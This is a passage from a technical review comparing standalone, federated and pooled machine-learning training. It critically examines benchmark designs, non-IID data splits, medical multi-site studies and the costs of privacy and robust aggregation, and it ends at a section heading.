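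A separate figure shows the results for DSSGD, the distributed algorithm, as curves without exact numbers. In these runs, participants trained on batches of 32 images instead of one. Shokri and Shmatikov report that sharing even 1% of parameters gave higher accuracy than standalone training, and that participants who took turns came close to the accuracy of pooled training. The distributed runs therefore support the paper's main conclusion, but not the two-decimal numbers in its introduction.

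The pooled baseline was also demanding, because it used the entire training set. Thirty participants with 1% each hold at most 30% of that set, so coming close to pooled training with so few participants is a stronger result than it seems. With 150 participants, the shares add up to 150% of the data, so some must overlap.

Shokri and Shmatikov also added noise for differential privacy, and found that joint training could still beat standalone training if many participants shared a large fraction of their parameters. But they plot accuracy against the privacy budget *per parameter*. If a participant uploads 10% of the convolutional MNIST network, a budget of 1 per parameter adds up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 10,550 per epoch, which guarantees practically no privacy.

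### The repetition with 4 to 50 participants

Lyu and colleagues ran DSSGD to compare it with their own method, which deliberately gives participants different models. They used the same datasets, network designs and share sizes, with 4, 15, 30 or 50 participants who took turns and uploaded 10% of their changes. Their "distributed" figures therefore do come from distributed training. The accuracy of training on pooled data rises with the number of participants, so they evidently pooled only those participants' data.

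| Task and network | Participants | Standalone | Distributed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 93.81% | 96.25% | 96.58% |
| | 50 | 94.05% | 98.83% | 98.58% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4 | 87.39% | 91.67% | 91.68% |
| | 50 | 88.80% | 97.35% | 96.85% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 4 | 80.24% | 91.78% | 90.50% |
| | 50 | 81.60% | 96.19% | 95.44% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 4 | 57.85% | 78.34% | 75.40% |
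| | 50 | 59.18% | 89.21% | 87.15% |

Distributed training beat standalone training in all 16 combinations of task, network and number of participants. On MNIST it stayed within half a point of pooled training. On SVHN it beat pooled training in all eight cases, by 0.75 to 2.94 points.

Lyu and colleagues expected this from the regularisation hypothesis, for which they cite the 2015 paper. Their SVHN figures are better evidence for the hypothesis than the 93.12%, because the advantage is consistent and mostly too large to be chance in a test set of 10,000 images. Even so, the advantage may have arisen because the pooled network needed more regularisation.

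The two papers' results also differ by more than this advantage. In the repetition, the pooled convolutional network reached 95.44% on SVHN with 50,000 images, whereas Shokri and Shmatikov reached 92.99% with 100,000. The fully connected network trained on 1,000 SVHN images scored about 59% in one paper and 51% in the other. If unreported training details can shift a result by two to eight points, they could also account for a two-point lead over pooled training.

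It is also unclear which participant's standalone accuracy Lyu and colleagues report in the repetition. They write that they report the best accuracy for every regime, but then that they show "the worst accuracy" for standalone training. If they used the worst participant's accuracy, the gap would be exaggerated.

Their other results suggest that they didn't. They also divided the same total amount of data unequally. In one four-participant MNIST example, the shares were 437, 980, 150 and 833 images. The worst participant should be less accurate under an unequal division than when everyone has 600 images, but the reported standalone accuracy was higher with unequal shares in all 16 cases, as one would expect for the best participant. "Worst" probably means only that standalone training was the weakest regime. If so, the equal-share gaps in the table are, if anything, slightly smaller than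 those of a typical participant.

### Why the gap varies

In the repeat experiment with 50 participants, distributed training scored 30 points higher than standalone training for the fully connected network on SVHN, but less than 5 points higher for the convolutional network on MNIST.

Part of the reason is that the datasets leave different amounts of room for improvement. A convolutional network trained on 600 MNIST digits already gets about 94% right, so accuracy can rise by at most about 6 points. House numbers vary in colour, font, lighting and surroundings, so 1,000 photographs cover much less of their variation than 600 digits cover in MNIST.

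The choice of network matters because a convolutional network's filters detect an edge or a curve wherever it appears in an image. A fully connected network has to learn the same shape separately at each position, which takes many more examples. On SVHN in the 2015 results, pooling added 33 points for the fully connected network and 11 for the convolutional one. Using the convolutional network instead of the fully connected one raised the standalone score by 30 points, nearly as much as the fully connected network gained from pooling a hundred times the data.

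However, the ranking of tasks depends on the measure, and MNIST gained more from pooling when gains are measured by the relative reduction in error rate. Pooling cut the convolutional network's error rate on MNIST from 6.84% to 0.83%, a factor of eight. It cut the fully connected network's error rate on SVHN from 48.64% to 15.24%, a factor of three.

Each participant in this design brings another 1% of the dataset, so adding participants adds data, but the gains shrink quickly. For the fully connected network on SVHN, increasing the number of participants from one to four added about 20 points, and increasing it from four to fifty added another 11. This may be why Shokri and Shmatikov, whose smallest group had 30 participants, found that the number of participants mattered less than the fraction of parameters they shared.

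Later benchmarks often divide a fixed dataset instead, so more participants means smaller shares. In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) split the CIFAR-10 photographs into unequal shares. When the number of participants rose from 10 to 100, average standalone accuracy fell from 48% to 33%, and the accuracy of FedAvg followed by further local training fell from 71% to 61%. The effect of adding participants therefore can't be compared directly between the two designs.

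### Weaknesses of the design

The biggest limitation is that all participants drew their data from the same distribution. In the mean-estimation model from earlier, the variance between participants, $v$, is then zero, and every additional partner lowers the error. Pooling was therefore practically certain to help, and the experiments could only measure by how much. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues called Shokri and Shmatikov's evaluation limited and objected that it considered neither unequal amounts of data nor non-IID data. Lyu and colleagues tested unequal amounts but left non-IID data to future work.

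Identical distributions also weaken an argument in the later paper. Lyu and colleagues enlarged each participant's data a hundredfold with slight rotations and shifts to train a generator of artificial images. They say that augmentation can't replace collaboration, because augmented local data don't represent the global distribution. In their experiments, though, each participant's data already follow the global distribution, and participants just have too few examples. Augmentation might have helped the standalone classifiers, which apparently trained without it.

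Both papers report the best test accuracy reached during training. This uses the test set to decide when to stop, which a real participant can't do, and it favours the regime whose accuracy fluctuates most. Morafah, Wang and Lin (2023), in *A Practical Recipe for Federated Learning Under Statistical Heterogeneity Experimental Design*, measured how much the choice of round matters by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and data divided very unevenly among participants. Accuracy varied by up to 7 points over the last ten rounds, and the final round differed from the average by about 4 points. They recommend reporting the average accuracy over the last several rounds.

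The fluctuations are presumably smaller when the shares are identically distributed. But Lyu and colleagues took the maximum over participants as well as rounds, so they had up to 5,000 models to choose from in a distributed run with 50 participants, compared with 100 in a pooled run. The larger choice of models can't be the main reason distributed training led on SVHN, because its lead was largest with only four participants.

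The amount of training also differed. At one image per step, a standalone participant with 1,000 images takes 100,000 steps in 100 epochs. Fifty participants taking turns make 5 million steps on the shared model, and so does the pooled run. Unless the standalone models had stopped improving long before the end, part of the gap is due to undertraining.

Both papers attribute the gap to overfitting in the standalone models, and neither paper's accuracy tables include training accuracy. A network that classifies 59% of test images correctly has overfitted if it memorised its 1,000 training images, but not if it still gets many of them wrong. Overfitting is the likelier explanation because the network has hundreds of parameters per training image, but the papers infer it from test accuracy alone.

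Finally, all the networks were small and started from random weights. The experiments on pretrained weights showed that a participant that starts from a suitable public model may have much less to gain from others.

### Uneven shares

Most benchmarks since then have divided the data unevenly. One popular method, which goes back to McMahan and colleagues, gives each participant images from only two of the ten classes in MNIST or CIFAR-10. Another draws each participant's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven they are. With a large $\alpha$, all participants have nearly the same mix of classes, and with a small $\alpha$, each has images mostly from one or two classes.

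Hussaini and colleagues compared these divisions with identically distributed shares, using 100 participants. They tested every model on the participants' own kinds of images and on the whole mix.

| Dataset and division | Standalone, own mix | FedAvg, own mix | Standalone, whole mix | FedAvg, whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, identical mix | 92.8% | 98.7% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| MNIST, two classes each | 99.1% | 85.7% | 19.6% | 85.8% |
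| CIFAR-10, identical mix | 36.2% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | 48.4% | 62.3% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes each | 85.7% | 31.1% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The first row, which uses FedAvg as the joint method, is close to the result obtained ten years earlier, in 2015, for the convolutional network on MNIST. When each participant has two classes, the ranking of the methods on participants' own data reverses.

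The reversal is partly an artefact, because dividing the data this way also changes the task. A participant that sees only threes and eights has to tell two digits apart, where guessing would be right half the time, while the shared model has to choose among ten. When tested on all ten digits, the standalone models score just under 20% because they recognise nearly all images of their own two digits and none of the others. FedAvg's low score on CIFAR-10, however, is a real failure, because the same algorithm classified twice as many images correctly when the same photographs were spread evenly among participants.

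In *Whom to Trust?*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with 15 participants and also tested pooled training. When each participant held two CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 88.0% for standalone training, 87.9% for pooled training and 64.4% for FedAvg. When a Dirichlet distribution set the shares, the figures were 83.9%, 87.9% and 70.3%. FedAvg was less accurate than standalone training in both cases, while pooled training nearly equalled it in the first and beat it by 4 points in the second. For these participants, the loss of accuracy came from how FedAvg combines models, not from other participants' data.

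Their absolute numbers warrant some caution. They report 99.3% for pooled training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, whereas *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) reports about 91% for pooled training on the same dataset. A better network is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

FedAvg had a large advantage in other benchmarks with Dirichlet shares. *Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) used $\alpha=0.5$ and reported accuracies of 57% for FedAvg and 37% for standalone training on CIFAR-10, 74% and 45% on handwritten characters, and 87% and 67% on news articles. The test set most likely explains the disagreement. A standalone accuracy of 37% would be very low for a participant tested on its own few common classes, but it is plausible on the full mix of classes.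 Training was also short, at ten rounds of one epoch each.

*FedRS-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of aerial and satellite images. In one uneven division among participants, FedAvg reached 62.3% and the average standalone model 20.6%. A gap that large is probably due more to classes missing from participants' training data than to overfitting.

### How much unevenness costs joint training

Several studies vary in steps how unevenly the data is divided among participants. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025), the accuracy of federated training fell from 69% to 55% as class proportions became more uneven. Changing only the batch size moved accuracy by 6.5 points when the data was uneven, compared with 3.6 points when participants' shares were identically distributed.

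How much an uneven split of classes lowers accuracy depends on the task. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) found that it clearly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made little difference on MNIST until each participant had images of a single digit. MNIST, which both early studies used, is therefore a poor test of whether joint training can cope with heterogeneity.

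An easy dataset can hide the accuracy lost through joint training, even when participants' data are identically distributed. *A Thorough Assessment* found that, on such data, FedAvg was only 0.2 points below pooled training on Fashion-MNIST but 4.4 points below it on CIFAR-10. The kind of heterogeneity matters too. When participants' images differed in noise rather than in classes, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, falling from 66.1% to 65.8% at a high level of heterogeneity.

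Unequal *amounts* of data do not seem to harm federated training, and may help it. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) divided brain scans among eight simulated sites to train a model that detects Alzheimer's disease. Federations with unequal sites did better than those with equal ones, particularly when scans were scarce, and came close to pooled training. In Hussaini and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, unequal shares also raised FedAvg's accuracy, from 64.8% to 67.2%, while average standalone accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.0%. Federated training may benefit because a participant with a large share trains a good model by itself, which improves the averaged model. Diminishing returns would explain the fall in standalone accuracy, since participants with small shares lose more than those with large shares gain.

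*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) divided 200 engines from a benchmark for predicting engine failure equally among four participants. When all the engines came from the same subset of the benchmark, the prediction error was 15.02 for standalone training, 14.16 for FedAvg and 14.02 for pooled training, so FedAvg achieved about 86% of the improvement from pooling. When the engines came from two different subsets, pooling helped much more, lowering the error from 17.92 to 13.77, but the same FedAvg code failed. Heterogeneity had made the other participants' data more valuable but harder for FedAvg to use.

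Algorithms designed for heterogeneous data don't reliably solve this. SCAFFOLD, which in theory removes the bias from local steps, beat FedAvg by 12 points in one of Morafah and colleagues' two tests of shared models and lost by 5 points in the other. It also failed to converge to a good model in many *FedRS-Bench* settings.

Even so, joint training comes close to pooled training in many recent benchmarks. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a collection of medical tasks that combine several types of data, the difference was typically below 1 to 1.5%. The exception was a chest X-ray dataset on which pooled training was nearly 7% more accurate than the best federated algorithm. Sometimes a federated algorithm did better than pooled training. *Med-MMFL* suggests that varied local updates may be responsible, but comparing the best of several federated algorithms with a single pooled baseline also favours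 federated training.

When researchers divide a benchmark themselves, they choose how uneven the division is, and that choice can determine which training regime performs best. In Morafah and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, which tested standalone models on each participant's own classes, standalone training was competitive with joint training at $\alpha=0.05$. From about $\alpha=0.8$ upward, FedAvg did nearly as well as with identically distributed data. When Abourayya and colleagues gave each participant two CIFAR-10 classes, their own method beat standalone training by only 0.02 points, and they question whether such divisions are a sensible test of collaboration. The photographs in CIFAR-10 provide no basis for choosing an $\alpha$ that would resemble a group of real hospitals.

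## Comparisons across real institutions

A comparison that keeps the real divisions of data between hospitals or blood-donation centres doesn't depend on an arbitrary $\alpha$. Most of these studies still simulate the training. Researchers hold all the records in one place, since they couldn't otherwise compute the pooled baseline, then keep each institution's share separate and run the three regimes there. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, cite a review that found only about 5% of federated studies in healthcare involved real deployment. They installed their own software at five institutions in four countries, but their accuracy results come from a simulation with English data.

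### Blood counts and wisdom teeth

Zhang and colleagues trained models to detect iron deficiency from a routine blood count. They used 54,446 samples from 25 donation centres in INTERVAL, a trial of English blood donors, or about 2,200 per centre on average. The model was a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Their federated method, FedMAP, gives each centre its own model and penalises that model for differing from what the centres have in common. It resembles the loosely coupled methods described earlier, except that it also learns the form of the penalty.

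The table compares their mean AUCs with those from the wisdom-tooth study by Rubak and colleagues.

| Task and test data | Standalone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron deficiency, each of 25 centres | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Wisdom teeth, each of 8 dentists' own images | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Wisdom teeth, common test set | 0.672 | 0.757 | 0.831 |

On participants' own data, the gains from federated training were similar for teeth (0.035) and blood (0.027), though only the gain for blood was statistically significant. On the common test set, federated training looks far more valuable for teeth than for blood.

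The bigger difference is how much of the benefit of pooling each federated model achieved. The blood-count model achieved all of it, while the dental model achieved 40% on the dentists' own images and about half on the common test set. The blood-count network has only a few thousand weights, and its data come from one trial in one country. The dental network is far larger, each dentist had at most about 640 training images, and the images came from five public collections. The dentists also labelled somewhat differently, with an average agreement of 0.81 (1 is perfect) on 50 images that all eight examined.

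The training procedures also differed. The dental participants exchanged models only five times and ended with one shared model, while FedMAP fitted a model to each centre. The pooled blood-count model was not fitted to individual centres, so the tie between federated and pooled training may overstate how well federated training compares. The pooled model might have come out ahead if it had been trained further at each centre.

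Of the 25 centres, 24 improved with federated training. The one that got slightly worse had the highest standalone AUC, 0.898. The correlation between a centre's standalone score and its gain was −0.74, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakest centres benefited most.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain is the federated score minus the standalone score. Let $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the centres' standalone and federated scores. If the two scores were completely unrelated, the correlation between standalone score and gain would still be

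$$-\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_f^2}}$$

With the reported values of 0.029 and 0.020, this is −0.82. The eight dentists' scores on their own images give a correlation of −0.68, even though federated training only slightly reduced the spread between dentists, from 0.061 to 0.054.

For blood counts, the spread between centres fell by almost a third, which is better evidence that the weak centres caught up. Median AUCs for the English health regions ranged from 0.759 to 0.876 with standalone training and from 0.844 to 0.909 with federated training.

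### Small sites and unusual sites

An experiment that changes only the number of records avoids the problem with the correlation. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment and also compared the three regimes. They used records of 22,234 people starting HIV treatment at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. Their fully connected networks predicted four outcomes from measurements such as age, viral load and immune-cell counts. The table shows AUCs for standalone training and for the best federated and pooled methods.

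| Outcome | Standalone | Best federated | Best pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within one year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Death within three years | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Tuberculosis within one year | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| AIDS-defining cancer within one year | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Jackson and colleagues write that federated training substantially outperformed standalone training, which overstates gains of 0.008 to 0.019. The gains differed a lot between sites. Haiti (13,456 patients) gained almost nothing on any task, while Mexico (1,424) and the two Honduran sites (382 and 283) gained much more.

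To isolate the effect of size, the researchers resampled the patients into six artificial sites with the same mix of people, so that only the number of records differed. Smaller sites again tended to gain more. But size explains only part of the pattern, because the gains often didn't match those of the real sites of the same size, and one Honduran site gained much more than the other in the real data.

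Haiti's dataset is both large and unusual. HIV is several times as common there as in the other countries, and clinics have fewer resources for treatment and collect data differently. In the mean-estimation model from earlier, either a large dataset or a large distance from the other participants would be enough to remove the benefit of joining, so the Haitian result can't show which mattered more.

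Jackson and colleagues also varied how much the sites differed, by sorting the Brazilian patients into clusters and building artificial sites from them. As the sites became less alike, both federated algorithms got worse on all four outcomes. For cancer, standalone training did better than both when the sites were very different, but pooled training was still the best. The other sites' records were evidently still useful, but the federated algorithms failed to use them. Abourayya and colleagues found the same with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 photographs.

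The intensive-care study by Burkhart and colleagues shows that pooling can add little when every participant has plenty of data. Pooling the three institutions' records raised the AUC of the decision-tree models, which transferred poorly between institutions, by only 0.002. The event-prediction networks transferred much better, but pooling raised their AUC by only 0.006. Even when patterns transfer well, pooling doesn't help much if each institution can already learn them from its own patients.

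### Training longer instead of adding data

In the same study, longer training helped at every institution. The table gives the AUC at each institution, averaged over 12 outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. The federated row uses FedAvg with server momentum, which performed slightly better than plain FedAvg.

| Training | Chicago | Northwestern | Beth Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data, one epoch | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
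| Federated, one epoch | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Pooled, one epoch | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| Own data, five epochs and more regularisation | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| Pooled, five epochs and more regularisation | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |

At all three institutions, a network trained longer on local data did better than one trained for one epoch on the pooled data. Chicago, the smallest institution, seemed to gain 0.020 from pooling after one epoch but gained only 0.004 after five. One epoch on the pooled data takes more than five times as many steps as one on Chicago's data, so most of the gain after one epoch probably came from the extra steps rather than from the other hospitals' data.

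The federated models didn't consistently beat the one-epoch local models, let alone the five-epoch ones. They may also have had too few consecutive training steps, since each hospital went through its records only once, in ten portions. It is unknown how close five epochs of federated training would have come to 0.801 at Chicago.

Increasing the rounds of exchange from one to five raised the mean AUC from 0.767 to 0.779. Ten rounds raised it to 0.781, and fifty brought no further gain. The choice of algorithm mattered far more. FedAdam, in which the server adapts its step size to earlier updates, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training, so a hospital consortium that tried only FedAdam would have concluded that federated training doesn't work on these records.

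The medical benchmark *Med-MMFL* also has a gap that differences between institutions can't explain. On its chest X-rays with written reports, the exception noted earlier, pooled training reached an AUC of 92.4 out of 100, and the best federated result was 84.8. With three participants, FedAvg scored 83.0 when they received similar shares and 84.1 when the shares were most uneven, whereas similar shares should have narrowed the gap if heterogeneity were the cause. The federated schedule or its settings are more likely causes.

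Only the benchmark's brain-tumour scans come with a natural division, by the five centres that contributed them. On that division, the gap between pooled and federated training was larger than the 1 to 1.5% that the benchmark reports as typical. The score, again out of 100, measures the overlap between the tumour regions marked by the model and those marked by experts. Pooled training scored 84.9, FedAvg 81.8, and the best of the six federated algorithms 82.4. The benchmark also reports a gap of under one point on these scans, but that figure uses the best result across all algorithms and divisions, which came from an artificial division among three participants with similar shares.

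### Can federated training beat pooled training?

Several recent studies report that federated training can outperform training on pooled data. Theory gives some reason to expect this when participants differ and each gets its own model, but most of the reported gains involve a single shared model. The hypothesis that federated training acts as a regulariser would explain these gains, but so would a poorly trained pooled model.

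*Federated Survival Analysis in Healthcare* (Moreno-Blasco, Ihalapathirana et al., 2026) compares the regimes on breast-cancer patients from several real centres. The full collection has 1,088 patients, of whom 151 died during follow-up. The main experiment used five centres with 162 to 311 patients each. Survival models predict how long a patient will live. The C-index measures how often a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows mean scores on the centres' own test patients over ten training runs.

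| Model | Standalone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.732 |
| DeepSurv, a neural network | 0.618 | 0.727 | 0.707 |
| Random survival forest | 0.687 | 0.724 | 0.746 |

The order of the regimes depends on the model, even with the same patients. Cox regression gives a patient with measurements $z$ a relative risk of $\exp(\beta^\top z)$. Training chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that maximise

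$$\sum_{i\ \text{died}}\Big[\beta^\top z_i-\log\sum_{q\in R_i}\exp(\beta^\top z_q)\Big]$$

where $R_i$ contains everyone still under observation when patient $i$ died. Each death is thus a comparison with other patients. A centre that trains on its own records can compare its patients only with each other, so the local losses don't add up to the pooled loss. The exact match between averaged gradients and pooled training, which holds for ordinary losses, therefore fails here even if the centres exchange gradients at every step.

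DeepSurv uses the same loss as Cox regression, with a neural network in place of $\beta^\top z$, so the loss alone can't explain why federated training failed with Cox regression but performed best with DeepSurv. The amount of training may have contributed. Moreno-Blasco and colleagues matched the total number of steps, which gave each of the five centres only a fifth as many consecutive steps as the pooled model. This could have left Cox regression undertrained but kept the more flexible DeepSurv from overfitting.

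The DeepSurv result is also fragile. The difference in C-index was not statistically significant. When the researchers left out one centre, pooled training scored slightly higher than federated training (0.677 against 0.671), but when they left out two, federated training scored much higher (0.724 against 0.650). One of the five centres recorded only nine deaths across its training and test patients. The ten repetitions show how much results vary with the random start of training, but they all use the same few deaths.

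Federated models also gave more accurate survival probabilities than pooled ones, according to the integrated Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Pooled DeepSurv scored 0.269 and pooled Cox regression 0.290, while even the standalone versions scored below 0.17. Training on more data shouldn't make a model worse than a constant guess, so it is more likely that the researchers made an error in computing probabilities for the pooled models. If so, the federated models' better scores are little evidence that federated training gives more accurate probabilities than pooling.

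Yang, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling*, avoid the problem with the Cox loss by dividing time into intervals and predicting the probability that an engine fails in each interval if it has survived until then. Each engine then contributes its own series of yes-or-no outcomes, so the loss is again a sum over participants. They tested a recurrent network on four NASA datasets of simulated jet-engine sensor readings, dividing each dataset's 100 to 260 training engines among ten artificial participants. Errors in predicted remaining life are measured in flight cycles. The standalone figures are averages over the participants, and the other two columns are based on five repetitions.

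| Collection | Standalone: C-index, error | Federated: C-index, error | Pooled: C-index, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operating condition, one fault | 0.686, 26.9 | 0.787, 17.7 | 0.838, 17.3 |
| Six conditions, one fault | 0.743, 24.9 | 0.848, 18.0 | 0.837, 19.0 |
| One condition, two faults | 0.674, 27.9 | 0.743, 17.6 | 0.814, 13.4 |
| Six conditions, two faults | 0.731, 22.5 | 0.758, 20.4 | 0.827, 16.0 |

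Federated training beat the average standalone model on all four collections, as expected when each participant has between 10 and 26 engines. It beat pooled training on one of the four, by more than the variation between repetitions. However, the tuning favoured federated training, because Yang and colleagues chose the sensor window length and time intervals that worked best under it on the first collection, then used them for every regime. On the last collection, the best of the ten standalone models ranked engines better than the federated model (0.789 against 0.758), although picking the best of ten after seeing the results exaggerates what a participant could expect.

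Shaji, Kurian and colleagues (2026) applied a newer test, image generation, in *Federated Training Performs as Well as Centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion*. They trained models to produce brain scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, using about 7,300 scans from two American research collections, divided into five sites by study phase or scanner maker. They did not train standalone models. They measured the distance between generated and real scans in the feature space of a network pretrained on medical images. The federated model's scans were closer to real ones (1.14) than the pooled model's (1.84), but real training scans score 0.016. The federated scans were also less varied, and the researchers suggest that averaging pulls the model towards anatomy that all sites share. Because the distance depends mainly on the average scan, a generator that produces mostly typical brains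 can score well while missing unusual ones.

The pooled model also had less opportunity to learn because it took fewer training steps. Both models went through the data 2,000 times at the same learning rate. The pooled run used 16 processors and 160 scans per step, so it took about 46 steps per pass, while the federated sites used 20 scans per step and took roughly 50 to 90. In the experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues, the federated models had the disadvantage, with far fewer consecutive steps, and the ranking was the opposite. Shaji and colleagues report one trained model per regime, so chance in training could also account for some of the difference.

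Results for random forests conflict. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* reports that a federated forest explained 34% of the variance in one outcome, compared with 32% for a pooled forest, and reached an AUC of 0.79 on another task, compared with 0.75. A forest averages many decision trees, and trees grown at different sites may make less similar errors, which would improve the average. But in the breast-cancer study, the pooled forest was better. The survey study's federated linear regression performed identically to the pooled version, as expected, because there is an exact formula for combining regressions.

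In these studies, federated training beats pooled training by small margins and only on some measures or datasets, and differences in the number of training steps or in tuning often explain the gap. A pooled baseline that has not been properly tuned should therefore not be called an "upper bound". The results don't show that a hospital consortium able to pool its records would do better by keeping them apart.

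### A count of 8,149 comparisons

*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models to local and centralized* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review that counts outcomes across the medical literature from 2012 to March 2024. It covers 160 articles with 710 decentralised models, including federated models, models that participants average without a server, and ensembles whose members vote.

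Decentralised models beat standalone ones in 83% of comparisons of accuracy and 86% of comparisons of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Models trained on pooled data beat decentralised ones in 78% of comparisons of accuracy, but only 51% of comparisons of AUC.

A likely reason is that accuracy depends on a threshold above which the model counts a case as positive, while AUC doesn't. A federated model can rank patients well at every hospital and still give systematically higher scores at one of them, so no single threshold suits every hospital. Thresholds can also transfer badly to new data. In the dental study, Rubak and colleagues set a threshold for each standalone model on its own dentist's images and applied it to the common test set. One model then found 12.5% of the overlaps and another 91.5%, although their AUCs were almost equal (0.674 and 0.687). A hospital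 can fix much of this by choosing its own threshold, which requires some local labelled cases but no retraining.

Diniz and colleagues also asked how often the choice of regime determines whether a model is good enough, which they define as a score of at least 0.80. In at most 18% of comparisons, pooled training reached this threshold and decentralised training did not. When both reached it, the median difference between them was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. When decentralised training reached it and standalone training did not, the median improvement was 7.6 to 27 points. A fixed threshold of 0.80 is crude, however. Only 14% of the breast-cancer patients died during follow-up, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 86% accurate without identifying any of the patients who died.

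The percentages count individual comparisons, and some articles contributed far more than others. An article on obstetric records contributed four, while one on a new method for outlining organs and tissue in images contributed 180. Researchers who propose a federated method also have a motive to tune it harder than the standalone baseline. The 83% is therefore good evidence of what researchers report, but weaker evidence of what a given hospital would gain. The near tie on AUC is more convincing because it agrees with the HIV and blood-count studies, which used data from real sites.

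### Hospitals that took no part

Almost all of these results come from test patients at the participating institutions. A consortium that wants to offer its model to other hospitals needs to test it at a site that contributed no training data. Burkhart and colleagues ran such a test by training federated models at two institutions and testing them at the third. These models generally beat local training when there were few local records. A model trained at all three institutions generally did better there, so a new hospital could expect somewhat worse performance from the existing model than the members get.

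Three institutions in one country are a narrow basis for predicting results elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that blood counts vary between populations for genetic, environmental and economic reasons, and two of the five institutions where they installed their software are in India and The Gambia. Data from the English donors can't show whether a shared model would work there. The researchers are still waiting for the approvals they need to train across all five.

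## Participants whose own model is better, and adapting the shared one

In the blood-count study, 24 of 25 donation centres gained from federated training and one lost slightly, even though each centre had its own version of the model. When all participants get the same model, many more can lose, and this may not show in the mean gain. *Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) counted the participants whose model was worse than one they could train alone. One existing method, pFedMoE, left most participants worse off in five of eight data settings, and three others did so in at least three settings each.

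### Reddit users and simulated image owners

Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, were the first to compare the shared model with participants' own models at scale. They trained a shared network of 10 million parameters to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, who had 150 to 500 posts each. Each of the 5,000 rounds drew 100 users, so the average user took part in about six. They also trained a separate model from scratch on each user's posts, and tested both models on the last tenth of that user's posts.

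For a second task, they divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 simulated participants with moderately uneven mixes of classes. They measured each model's accuracy on every class in the common test set, then weighted each class's accuracy by that class's share of the participant's data.

The table shows how many participants had their own model that was better than the federated one. The "adapted" columns repeat the count after each participant trained the federated model further on its own data.

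| How the server combined updates | Words, shared model | Words, adapted | Images, shared model | Images, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7,377 (9.22%) | 28 (0.04%) | 1 of 100 | 0 |
| With differential privacy | 16,931 (21.16%) | 1,465 (1.85%) | 11 of 100 | 0 |
| Median instead of average | 41,720 (52.15%) | 14,809 (18.72%) | 34 of 100 | 0 |

The 7,377 users whose own models beat the shared one wrote simple but unusual text, such as "gucci gang" over and over. The shared model was about as accurate for them as for all users, predicting 20.3% of their words correctly compared with 20.0% overall. Their own models presumably did better because a model can learn repetitive text from few posts.

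These users also contributed little to the others. When Yu and colleagues retrained the shared model without them, mean accuracy fell by only 0.01 points. Even for the excluded users, accuracy fell by just 0.2 points.

### Why privacy and robustness cost unusual participants most

To provide differential privacy, the server shrinks large updates to a maximum size and adds random noise to the average. A participant that needs unusual changes to the model is likely to send a large update, so shrinking affects it more. Few other participants send similar updates, so the noise can more easily obscure the changes it needs.

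Median aggregation protects the model from malicious participants by using the median of each parameter's updates instead of the average, since a few extreme values can't move the median far. This also limits the influence of honest but unusual participants. In a typical word-prediction network, a user who never writes a word sends no change to that word's input weights. If fewer than half of the users in a round write it, the median update is zero and the weights stay the same, however large the other users' updates are. Kairouz and colleagues had also noted in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that both protections can make standalone models relatively stronger, particularly for untypical participants.

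The 21.16% understates the harm strong privacy would do in this experiment. The server limited each update to a size of 15 and averaged 100 of them, so one user could shift the average by at most 0.15. The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of only 0.01. With so little noise, $\varepsilon$ is above 100, which is practically no privacy guarantee, but the model failed to converge when the researchers added more. With 1,500 users per round, the same noise would be as large as the biggest shift one user could cause, which would give much stronger protection.

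### Four ways to adapt the shared model

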